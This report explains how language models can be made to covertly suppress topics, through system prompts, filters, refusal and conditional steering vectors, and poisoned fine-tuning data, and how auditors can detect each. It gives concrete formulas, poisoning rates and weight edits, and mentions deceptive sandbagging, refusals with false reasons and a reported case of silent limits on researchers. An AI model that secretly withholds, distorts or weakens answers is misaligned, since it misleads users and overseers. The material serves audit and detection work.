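# Covert topic suppression in language models: how it is built in and how it can be found

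## How a language model can be made to avoid a topic

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer to a question or a translation. Covert topic suppression means altering such a model, or the service around it, so that it refuses, evades or answers badly on chosen subjects but behaves normally on everything else, and so that users do not learn of this from reading the answer. Governments, companies and individual employees can have reasons to do this, and the easiest method takes one line of text. When censors block a website or delete a post, a reader can sometimes find a copy elsewhere, but a language model writes each answer anew, so users have no original to compare it with.

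### From text to answer

A model first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In the account given by *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a layer does not overwrite what came before it: it reads the running lists, computes something from them and adds the result. Researchers call the running lists the residual stream, and they call the numbers that a model computes at each layer its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the step at layer ℓ as

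h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h is the residual stream, and h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention part of the layer (Attn) has added its output. Attention mostly moves information between token positions. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), mostly transforms information at a single position and often retrieves facts. The final activations equal the embeddings plus everything the layers added. This makes a model easy to tamper with, because anyone who can add a term to this sum changes the input to every later layer.

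After the last layer, the model converts the activations into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because of this randomness, the same question can get a refusal one time and an answer the next.

The weights are the numbers that fix what each layer computes. They stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations change with every text. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Fine-tuning changes the weights again by training the pre-trained model further on selected examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant and to teach the assistant what to decline. The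 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system people use, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

### Where a restriction can sit

A model can first be made to avoid a topic through its training data, because it can't say much about a subject that the data barely covers. Developers routinely filter the data to remove duplicates, harmful material and sometimes examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Gaps can also arise without any decision by the developer. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that Western models avoided topics prohibited in China when users asked in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but not when they asked in Traditional Chinese. Censors had probably already removed material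 on these topics from the Simplified Chinese text used to train the models.

Fine-tuning is a more direct method, in which someone collects questions on the topic, pairs them with refusals or approved answers, and trains the model on the pairs. The developer can do this, and so can anyone else who has the weights. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of controls on running models, cites a demonstration by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning can disable a model's safety guardrails. The same access is enough to add a restriction. A third party's model can also inherit a restriction through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which can include refusals.

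A person with the weights can also edit them directly, by locating the part of the network that produces a behaviour and changing the weights there. Barez and colleagues caution that correctly locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour, because other parts of the network may compensate and an edit that works on one model may fail on another.

The remaining methods do not change the weights. While the model runs, the operator's software can add a steering vector, a direction in the space of activations, to the residual stream. Cyberey and Evans (2025) used this method in *Steering the CensorShip* to make open models refuse more or less often. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that switches refusal on and off need not capture everything a model uses to represent refusal. The operator can also adjust the final scores, without changing the activations, to make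 some words less likely.

An even simpler method is to use a system prompt, which is text that the operator places before the user's question, usually out of the user's sight. Nolan (2025) reported the best-known case in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. In February 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a line to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The company's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. Users noticed the line because xAI let them inspect its system prompts, and the company then removed it. If the prompt had been secret, users would have had only Grok's answers as evidence.

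Finally, a separate filter can be placed between the model and the user. Amazon and OpenAI both offer such filters as products. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a set of Polish models for which every request and response passes through a "Guard". If an answer breaks a rule, the Guard can return a fixed text, or it can send the model an internal instruction to repair the answer, check the new version and deliver only that. The user may then see no sign of the first draft. When the service streams an answer word by word, part of it may already have reached the user, so the Guard cuts the answer off and sends a refusal message, which makes the intervention visible.

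| Place | Who can insert it | What a user could see | What a holder of the weights could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, or anyone whose text gets into the training set | Thin or one-sided answers | The same answers; the weights contain no record of the missing text |
| Fine-tuning | The developer, or anyone able to train the model further | Refusals or rehearsed answers | Unusual activations on the topic, and changed weights if an earlier version is available |
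| Direct weight edit | Anyone able to alter the weights before others receive them | Much the same as after fine-tuning | A difference from the original file, if the original is available |
| Activation or score edit at run time | Whoever runs the model | Changed answers, with no hidden text to extract | Nothing |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the model or builds a product on it | Changed answers, and the prompt itself if it leaks or the operator publishes it | Nothing |
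| Separate filter | Whoever runs the service | An error, a stock message or an altered answer | Nothing |

Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them on their own machine gets any topic suppression that came from the training data, fine-tuning or weight edits, but not the operator's prompt, filter or run-time edits.

### Refusal and soft suppression

A refusal openly declines the request. In soft suppression, the answer seems to comply but omits, distorts or weakens the content on a topic. Noels and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "hard" and "soft" censorship.

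Suppose that a dam at Orvel, an invented place, collapsed in 2011 and killed two hundred people. Engineers had warned the ministry twice, and an inquiry blamed the ministry. The government later withdrew the inquiry's report and now attributes the collapse to rain. A user asks a chatbot why the dam failed.

The chatbot could reply that it cannot discuss the subject, which is a refusal. The user learns nothing about the dam but knows to look elsewhere. It could instead correctly give the date, the death toll and the course of the rescue, but leave out the warnings and the inquiry. It could repeat the official narrative that record rainfall broke the dam and the authorities responded quickly. Or it could offer a few vague sentences about how dams fail for many reasons and present them as its best effort, even though it can write two good pages on any other dam disaster. The omission, the official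 narrative and the deliberately weak answer are all soft suppression, and each leaves the user believing the question has been answered.

Some refusals are hard to classify. If the chatbot replies that it has no information about Orvel, it has declined openly but given a false reason, and the user will mistake the restriction for ignorance. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) treats partial refusals as a separate category, in which the model objects but then answers at least in part.

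The form of a refusal is a clue to its source. Noels and colleagues sort refusals into error messages, canned texts that recur word for word across different questions, and refusals that the model words anew each time. They assume that a rule outside the model produces the errors and canned texts, and that fine-tuning produces the newly worded refusals. This is a reasonable first guess, but fine-tuning can also teach a model to repeat one sentence exactly.

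Soft suppression is harder to establish because each form of it can also occur innocently. A model trained mostly on ministry press releases will blame the rain even if nobody has tampered with it, and a weak answer may come from a weak model. Every answer also leaves something out, so Noels and colleagues compare models to decide which omissions count. They treat a model's silence on a fact about a political figure as soft censorship if a set share of the models mention that fact. This rule is workable, but it can't detect an omission that all the models share. If the withdrawal of the Orvel report had removed the inquiry from every model's training data, no model would mention it and the rule would not flag the omission. Noels and colleagues also concede that intent is often impossible to assess, so they do not require an omission to be deliberate.

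Counting only refusals misses a good deal of censorship, so a low refusal rate is weak evidence that a model is uncensored. Noels and colleagues analysed answers from 14 models, with most of the answers coming from an existing dataset. They found that censorship was usually either hard, such as a refusal, or soft, such as an omission, but rarely both.

### What a provider can hide

A provider can hide three separate facts about a restriction: that it exists, which topics trigger it, and that it affected a particular answer. It can disclose any of these and hide the others. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes seven "hard constraints", including one against serious help with weapons capable of mass casualties, so both the policy and what it covers are public. A service that returns a stock message when a question contains a word from an unpublished list reveals that a policy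 exists and that it applied to this question, but hides the list. Anyone who looked could read Grok's instruction to leave out certain sources and see what subject it covered, but individual answers did not indicate that sources were missing.

In this report, a restriction is covert when the user is not told, at the time of the answer, that it was applied. A published policy can therefore still be covert, while a policy with secret triggers is not covert if users are told whenever it is applied. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself but should make clear that it is not helping. It also should not practise "deceptively sandbagging", which means giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best available. In June 2026 Fortune reported an accusation of "secret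 sabotage" against Anthropic over limits that its model Claude Fable 5 silently applied to AI researchers and developers.

### Safety and censorship

All the methods described so far have uses other than censorship. A developer who wants a model to withhold instructions for making a nerve agent and an official who wants it to withhold the history of a massacre can use the same fine-tuning with different examples. Cyberey and Evans go further and argue that safety training and censorship share one objective, to keep the model from producing what its trainer does not want, and that whether a restriction is called safety or censorship depends on the observer's values. Yadav and colleagues reserve "censorship" for refusals tied to the suppression of politically sensitive content.

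The narrower test is easier to apply, but it still requires someone to judge that a topic is political and that the stated harm is a pretext. Restrictions built with the same methods are also not all equivalent. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, asks whether the missing content is genuinely harmful or whether its absence serves an institution's interests. Examining activations and weights cannot settle that question. It can show that a model treats a topic differently, but calling this censorship also requires a judgement about whether the model should treat the topic that way.

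### What an auditor can see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify audits by the auditor's access. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also read the weights and activations and fine-tune the model. They add "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, internal documents and deployment details.

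*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access has the advantage of showing how the system behaves in practice, including the effects of any prompt or filter that a copy of the weights would lack. Its weakness, according to Casper and colleagues, is that the auditor cannot study the parts separately and so cannot tell a filter's effects from the model's.

Camargo (2026) proves a version of this in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*. Let P(w) be a model's probability for the next word w, and let Q(w) be any other set of probabilities that an operator would prefer, provided Q gives zero probability to every word that P rules out. If the operator adds log(Q(w)/P(w)) to the score of each word, the output follows Q exactly. For example, suppose a model completes "the Orvel dam failed because of" with "neglect" 80% of the time and "rain" 20%. Adding log(0.1/0.8),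 about −2.08, to the score for "neglect" and log(0.9/0.2), about 1.50, to the score for "rain" changes the probabilities to 10% and 90%. A different model with those probabilities in its weights and no adjustment would produce the same text equally often, so no number of questions can distinguish the two.

The attribution problem is that outputs can show that behaviour has changed without showing which part of the system changed it. Camargo presents the result as a limit on inference and offers no evidence that large providers secretly make such adjustments. The limit is also weaker when an auditor can examine more than the outputs, such as open weights or a readable prompt.

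An auditor needs a control even to show that behaviour has shifted. The control can be a matched question, place or model believed to be free of the filter. For Orvel, the auditor could ask about a similar dam in another country, ask the same question from abroad, or put it to a different developer's model. The comparison between Simplified and Traditional Chinese used the script as its control. Camargo proposes running a reference copy of the model alongside the public service, or reversing the order of two names in a question to see whether a preference remains.

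Yadav and colleagues reduce each politically loaded prompt to its topics and ask only whether the model can answer questions about them. If the model refuses this reduced question, they count the refusal as censorship. This control can mislead because it removes most of the task along with the provocation. A chatbot could agree to answer questions about the Orvel dam, and so count as uncensored, but then blame the rain when asked what went wrong there.

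## Refusal vectors: switching on refusal inside a running model

A refusal vector is a steering vector that makes a running model decline requests it would otherwise answer. Much of the research on refusal vectors is about removing refusals, often to show how fragile safety training is, but the same vector with the opposite sign adds them.

### Computing the vector

The calculation needs two sets of prompts: R, which the model refuses, and N, which it answers. Researchers run the model on every prompt, record the activations h at a chosen layer and token position, and average them within each set. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

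r = (mean of h over R) − (mean of h over N)

Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has the same direction and length 1. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes the vector this way. The vector isolates refusal only to the extent that the two sets of prompts are otherwise alike. If every refused prompt were about dams and every answered prompt were about cooking, r would mix refusal with the topic of dams.

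Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the single refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones, sorting prompts by harmfulness rather than by how the model responded. This produced a candidate vector for each layer at several token positions. They tested the candidates on further prompts and kept the one that best stopped refusals when erased and caused them when added, while changing little else.

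They repeated this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Erasing the direction made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

### One direction or several

Later work has confirmed that one vector can switch refusal on or off, but has found that more than one direction is involved. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusing. When a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's refusals) makes a model comply with a request, the model can still represent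 that request as harmful.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some prompts were dangerous, while others were incomplete or asked for something the model couldn't do. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rising together. The directions differed mostly in the form of refusal they produced, which could be a statement of policy, a request for missing context or a softer deflection. An auditor who searches answers for "I cannot" would therefore miss some steered refusals.

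Political refusals may also have their own direction. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found a political-sensitivity direction that, in one model, hardly overlapped with the safety direction. Removing the political direction ended political refusals in all five models tested this way. Removing sentiment, formality or random directions reduced refusals by at most 8.3 percentage points.

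### Steering by a set amount

Cyberey and Evans sort prompts by the model's own behaviour. They sample the first few words of several answers, look for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "Sure", and give each prompt a refusal score between −1 and 1. Prompts with stronger scores count for more in the averages, and prompts with scores near zero supply a neutral reference point. To steer the model, they replace the activations h of every token with

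h′ = h − proj(h) + λ·k·v

Here v is the refusal vector scaled to length 1, and proj(h) is the part of h that lies along v, measured from the reference point. The number k is an estimate of how far along v the activations lie when the model is almost certain to refuse. The operator chooses λ, usually between −1 for compliance and 1 for refusal.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with the reference point at the origin, v = (1, 0) and k = 4. The first coordinate measures refusal, and the second stands for everything else about the request. A harmless question might give h = (−3, 2), which is on the compliant side. Its projection is (−3, 0), and subtracting this leaves (0, 2). With λ = 1, the update adds (4, 0), so h′ = (4, 2). The refusal coordinate moved from −3 to 4, and the other coordinate did not change. Setting λ = −1 would give (−4, 2) instead.

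Arditi and colleagues add the vector without the subtraction. In this example, adding 4v would move (−3, 2) to (1, 2) and a more suspicious request at (2, 2) to (6, 2), so the gap between the two would remain. Cyberey and Evans's update moves both requests to (4, 2), so the refusal coordinate at the point of the edit no longer depends on what the user asked.

Cyberey and Evans tested the update on 300 requests from Alpaca, a collection of mostly everyday instructions, and used a classifier to estimate the probability that each answer was a refusal. With λ = 1, the average probability rose from 0.01 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.01 to 0.47 in Llama-2-7B. It reached 0.69 in Yi-1.5-6B and at least 0.98 in the other five models. The surprisingly weak result for Llama-2-7B shows that a direction can predict refusal well but be poor at causing it, since a prompt's position along v predicted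 refusal better in that model than in any other (a correlation of 0.95, against 0.71 in Llama-3.1-8B).

Cyberey and Evans used the same approach to find a vector for thought suppression, in which a reasoning model ends its reasoning almost immediately.

### Why blanket refusal is easy to notice

A vector that acts on every request is of little use for covert suppression, because users would notice within minutes. A model that refuses harmless requests 93% of the time would answer two in a row only about 0.5% of the time (0.07 × 0.07). The stated reasons are also strange. When Cyberey and Evans asked a steered Llama-2-7B for a haiku, it declined because it could not promote violence, hate or discrimination. At λ = 0.8, it said it could not write a haiku because it was not a poet, but then wrote one.

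Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) did not test adding refusal in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark for the side effects of steering, because they took it as known that this makes models refuse every prompt and saw nothing useful to measure. An operator could choose a smaller λ, but that would also weaken refusal on the topic the operator wanted to suppress.

### Adding a topic switch

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, solve this problem with a second vector. Their condition vector c represents a kind of request, such as hate speech or legal questions, and the software adds the refusal vector v only when the activations resemble c closely enough:

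h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c(h)))·α·v

The term proj_c(h) is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is the cosine similarity between that part and h. The function f returns 1 if the similarity passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, and α sets the strength of the steering. With c = (1, 0), activations of (3, 4) have a similarity of 0.6 and activations of (1, 4) have a similarity of about 0.24. If the threshold is 0.5, the software steers the first request but not the second. Lee and colleagues apply a further transformation to the projection, and for some models they steer when the similarity is below the threshold instead of above it.

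Both vectors come from comparing contrasting sets of prompts. A statistical method picks out the direction of greatest variation, instead of taking a simple difference of averages. The software checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If the condition is met, the software adds v at every step of the answer.

Lee and colleagues tested this on seven models with 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of prompts refused, first for harmful prompts and then for harmless ones.

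| Model | No steering | Refusal vector alone | With condition vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
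| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |

The switch removes nearly all of the blanket refusal. In Hermes 2 Pro, refusals of harmless prompts fall from 91.8% to 2.4%, or 12 of the 500 prompts, compared with 5 without steering. Someone using that model for ordinary tasks would probably not notice the difference. However, about one harmful prompt in six still gets an answer. Some of these failures come from the switch and some from the refusal vector, which made Danube 3 refuse only 77.1% of harmful prompts even when the vector was always on.

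Lee and colleagues also built conditions for five categories narrower than "harmful", including health advice and legal opinions, and could add refusal to one category or to several at once. By reversing the comparison, they could make a model refuse everything except one category. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech differs more in meaning from the other categories. The method is also sensitive to the choice of layer and threshold, and values that work well for one model can be useless for another.

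None of these tests involved a subject as narrow as a single event. To suppress the Orvel collapse, an operator would need a condition that separated it from other dam failures, and the result for legal opinions suggests that the switch makes the most mistakes on such closely related subjects.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured how often steering a model to refuse harmful prompts also makes it refuse harmless ones. They took harmful prompts that a model had answered and used four steering methods, including conditional steering, to make it refuse them. They then tested the model on harmless prompts that had the same structure as the harmful ones or used the same alarming words. With conditional steering, the share of these harmless prompts that Llama 8B did not refuse fell from 97.1% to 70.8%, while its score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, fell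 by only 0.07 points. For Gemma 4B, the share fell by 22.0 points and the MMLU score by 0.52. Mistral 7B's share fell less, from 99.2% to 91.4%.

Conditional steering also missed many rewordings of the original harmful prompts, including paraphrases, misspellings and translations into French and Spanish. Llama 8B refused 81.5% of the original and reworded prompts combined, and Gemma 4B refused only 58.5%.

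These tests covered weapons, hacking and crime rather than politics, but they suggest that good scores on general benchmarks are weak evidence that no one has added a topic switch. An auditor would learn more by asking the model about topics closely related to the suspected one.

### Political refusals in Qwen3-Next-80B

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) applied steering to political topics in a much larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They had found that searching for set phrases did not work on such models, which often respond to a sensitive question with the government's position instead of an apology.

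They therefore used a second language model as a judge, which labelled each of five answers per prompt as a refusal or not. They weighted the labels by the probability the model assigned to each answer and combined them into a score between −1 and 1. The judge also counted deflection, omission and state-aligned narratives as refusals, so their "refusal rate" covers both refusal and soft suppression. They used the same kind of judging to build and evaluate the vectors, so any systematic error by the judge would affect both.

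They also changed the calculation of the vector. A difference of averages treats a gap between the two sets as equally informative in every dimension, even though activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others. Their ridge-regularised vector corrects for this:

v ∝ (Σ + ρI)⁻¹ Δ

Here Δ is the difference between the averages, Σ describes how activations vary among the prompts the model answers, I is the identity matrix, and ρ is a small positive number that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose Δ = (2, 2) and the variance is 4 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, with no correlation between them. If ρ is close to zero, the result is roughly proportional to (0.5, 2). The second dimension gets four times the weight of the first because a gap of 2 is less likely to be ordinary variation there.

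The correction did not help by itself. When García-Ferrero and colleagues trained on a broad set of prompts that also included mathematics, code and conversation, the simple difference of averages reduced the refusal rate on 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics from 92.35% to 58.82%, while the ridge vector reduced it only to 67.07%. The rate fell to 23.82% only when they also weighted prompts by refusal score and measured from a neutral reference point, as Cyberey and Evans do. With that vector, the model's refusal rate on the harmful requests in JailbreakBench stayed at 99%.

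Two models with 4 billion parameters lost more of their safety behaviour. One refused 99% of JailbreakBench requests before steering and 55% after. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that the larger model represents political and safety refusals separately, while the smaller ones merge them.

Removing the 80B model's refusals on Chinese politics left most of its general ability intact, but its score on the engineering questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 76.88% to 67.70%. Philosophy fell from 72.95% to 69.54% and a programming test from 95.73% to 93.90%, while scores for health, school mathematics and following instructions barely changed. The drop in engineering shows how hard the side effects of such an edit are to predict.

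In the experiment more relevant to covert suppression, the researchers reversed the sign of the steering coefficient to add refusals. They tested the model on questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing, and on 100 general prompts. Without steering, the model refused 25% of the political questions. A small positive coefficient raised this to nearly 50% with minimal effect on the general prompts, and a larger one raised it to 72% with a modest increase in general refusals. When they tried to reach 100%, the model refused most of the general prompts too and became largely unusable. They reported benchmark scores only for removing refusals, so it is unknown how adding them affects mathematics or coding.

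Political questions were affected first even though this experiment had no topic switch, probably because the update added the same vector to every prompt and so preserved the differences between them. Political questions were likely closer to refusal already, so the same addition made the model refuse more of them. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) likewise found that refusal set in at different strengths for different political categories when researchers amplified a sensitivity direction. Plain steering can therefore suppress one topic more than others if the model already tends to avoid it. To target a topic that the model discusses freely, an operator would need something like Lee and colleagues' switch, and García-Ferrero and colleagues recommend a gated method for robust use.

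They also say that a carefully chosen training set could determine how the model refuses, including whether it deflects or omits information. Steering could then be used for soft suppression, but their experiment measured only how often the model refused.

### What traces steering leaves

Someone who has only the published weights cannot see run-time steering. They can compute a refusal vector from the weights, but researchers have found one in every safety-trained model discussed here, so finding one is not evidence of tampering.

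An operator can, however, write some edits into the weights. Arditi and colleagues show that erasing a direction during each run is equivalent to replacing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

The same algebra that removes refusals here would erase any other direction, and the edit leaves a distinctive pattern in the weights. An auditor who has the original file can see that every column of the difference between W′ and W is a multiple of r̂. Without the original, the auditor could still look for a direction that no matrix in the model can write to, since dozens of matrices would be unlikely to share one by chance. Adding a vector on every request is equivalent to adding a constant to one layer's output, which a comparison with the original would also reveal. A topic switch is harder to store this way because it requires a comparison with a threshold while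 the model runs.

An auditor with the serving code has much better evidence. The code must load the vectors and specify where to add them, and a conditional version must also contain the threshold. The auditor can't tell a condition vector's topic from its numbers, but can run thousands of varied questions and record which ones trigger it. The software that Lee and colleagues released already lets users review these similarity values. The auditor can also turn the edit off and ask the same question again, which gives a nearly perfect control. The code may also show that the operator steers some users and not others. Cyberey and Evans imagine a vendor that steers towards refusal for children and towards compliance for business customers. These checks work only if the auditor sees the code that actually serves the public.

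Someone who can see only the model's answers has to look for errors that steering causes. For Orvel, they could ask about other dam collapses, or ask harmless questions worded like the suspicious one, and check for refusals that make no sense. They could also rephrase or translate the original question to see whether the model answers. Because Lee and colleagues' method checks only the prompt, a request for the worst engineering disasters since 2000 might lead the model to describe Orvel when a direct question would not.

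Worse writing is another possible clue. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour and found that stronger steering generally had greater side effects. When they steered models with vectors built from English examples and then asked questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the answers tended to become less fluent and less relevant. Any steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also did more damage, though a prompt can leak. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) maps how steering one behaviour changes 67 behaviours. An auditor could in principle look for such a pattern in a public service, but would need an unsteered copy of the model for comparison.

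None of these clues proves that a refusal vector caused the refusals. A keyword filter also blocks innocent questions that contain a listed word, and a fine-tuned model can also refuse questions close to its forbidden topic.

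## Poisoned training data: refusals learned for one topic

Fine-tuning can confine refusals to one subject without the separate switch that conditional steering needs, because the training examples show the model both when to refuse and when to answer. Researchers call it data poisoning when someone plants such examples to change a model's behaviour without its users' knowledge.

Most research on poisoning concerns backdoors, in which a secret phrase in the prompt sets off the planted behaviour. A topic refusal needs no such phrase because any question about the topic sets it off. An auditor can therefore find it with a few ordinary questions if they think of the right topic.

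### How refusal becomes tied to a topic

To make a model refuse questions about the Orvel dam, someone would add harmless questions about it, paired with apologetic refusals, to an ordinary training set. On their own, these examples could also teach the model to refuse questions about other dams or about public inquiries, because they don't show which related questions it should still answer.

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, used contrasting examples to limit refusals to one topic. They took questions about men that the models were meant to refuse, rewrote them to ask about women or non-binary people, and paired the new versions with helpful answers. The questions were otherwise the same, so only the group mentioned indicated whether the models should refuse. Safety training had already taught the models how to refuse, so the new examples only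 had to change when they did.

The targets were men, the US Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. For gamers and lawyers, the model was trained to refuse questions that such people would ask, so a refusal can depend on who seems to be asking as well as on the subject. In the main test, 12% of the 10,000 training examples were part of the attack. After training, Llama 2 7B refused 88% to 93% of new questions on each target, but at most 3% of questions on other subjects.

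With 2% poisoned data, the average refusal rate on the targets was still 68%. For a narrower target, questions about the Democratic Party's health policy, poisoning only 0.2% of the data produced refusal rates of 73% in Llama 2 7B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. Hiding a single event is probably closer to this case than to making a model refuse all questions about men.

Poisoned data can also change what a model says about a subject without making it refuse. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites an attack in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the rate of negative responses from 0% to 40%. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, includes a case in which the trigger is a famous person's name.

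Models differ greatly in how easily they pick up planted behaviour. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to make 22 models mention names such as Tesla or Trump whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. They poisoned 3% of the preference data, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. On average, the attack made the names appear less than 1 percentage point more often in one model and 82 points more often in another. Larger models were not reliably safer.

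### Why average scores barely move

Suppose a topic makes up a share s of a test, a model normally gets a fraction a of the questions right, and a planted restriction makes it refuse a fraction r of the questions on the topic. The expected score falls by

s × a × r

Suppose 10 questions in a 10,000-question test, or 0.1%, are on the suppressed topic. If a model that normally gets 80% right now refuses 90% of the questions on that topic, it loses about seven correct answers (10 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 7.2), and its score falls from 80% to 79.928%. The standard error of a score on a test of this size is about 0.4 percentage points, more than five times the fall.

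Many benchmarks contain no questions on the suppressed topic, so their scores would not fall even that much. Al Mamun and colleagues' poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on safety tests and on MT-Bench, a general test of helpfulness. An owner who has the earlier version of a model can learn more by comparing the two versions' answers one by one, since nine new refusals on the same subject would stand out.

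### Who could insert the data

In Al Mamun and colleagues' main scenario, an outside attacker trains a small add-on for a public model and uploads it to a sharing site such as Hugging Face. The attacker needs suitable graphics processors, public training data and about 1,500 examples written with the help of a commercial language model. They do not need access to users' prompts or to the service that will run the model. The victim is a developer who downloads the add-on and builds a product with it.

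The other scenario is federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model on their private data and send only weight updates to a central server. When one in ten participants was malicious, the shared model refused about 59% of questions on the targeted subjects and fewer than 10% on other subjects. A model's own developer, or an employee who can alter its training data, could plant the same refusals more easily.

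The existing poisoning defences that Al Mamun and colleagues tested did not reliably catch the planted refusals.

One suggested defense is to check the refusals in a training set by hand. Safety training needs refusals in only about 3% of the examples, or 300 in a set of 10,000, and poisoning 1% of the set would add 100 more. One person could read all 400, but Al Mamun and colleagues consider manual checking impractical for large datasets. A developer who downloads a finished add-on usually has no training data to check.

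### From refusal to discrimination

Al Mamun and colleagues measure the effect on different groups with the demographic parity difference, ΔDP:

ΔDP = P(positive outcome | group A) − P(positive outcome | group B)

For a chatbot, the positive outcome is an answer. If it answers 98 of 100 questions from one group but 75 of the same questions from another, ΔDP is 23 percentage points. A value of zero means both groups get answers equally often. An auditor has to know which groups to compare, and ΔDP doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so a chatbot that gave one group worse medical advice could still score zero.

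The medical test used ChatDoctor, an open-source chatbot that asks patients for their name, age, gender and ethnicity before giving advice. The researchers started with a poisoned add-on for Llama 7B and trained it further on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients, as an unsuspecting developer might. They then asked the chatbot the same 100 medical questions as South Asian patients and as patients of other ethnicities. With 1% poisoned data, it refused 23% of the questions from South Asian patients and very few of the others, for a ΔDP of 23 points. A patient who was refused would not know that other people got an answer to the same question.

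The gaps were larger in nine other chat applications, in areas such as business, education, health and marketing. With 1% poisoned data, the highest refusal rate for the target group was 40% and the highest ΔDP was 38 points.

The CV screener asked a model to summarise each CV and then to judge from the summary whether the candidate suited the job. Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned the summarising step so that the model refused to summarise Stanford University graduates' CVs. A refusal contains none of the candidate's qualifications, so the next step treated the candidate as unqualified. A recruiter who saw only the final decisions would not know that the model had refused anything. With 1% poisoned data, the system rejected 27% of suitable Stanford graduates and 2% of candidates with otherwise identical CVs from other universities. The researchers report the difference between these rates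 (ΔDP) as about 27%, although by their definition it should be 25 percentage points.

### Add-ons, full fine-tuning and edited facts

Full fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves them alone and trains a small add-on, or adapter. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the add-on contains two thin matrices, A and B, for each weight matrix W that it modifies. Leaving out a scaling factor, the model then computes with

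W′ = W + BA

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, as in Al Mamun and colleagues' main tests, the two matrices together contain 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% as many. The team got all its results with add-ons of this kind, so a model can learn to refuse a topic without any change to its main weights.

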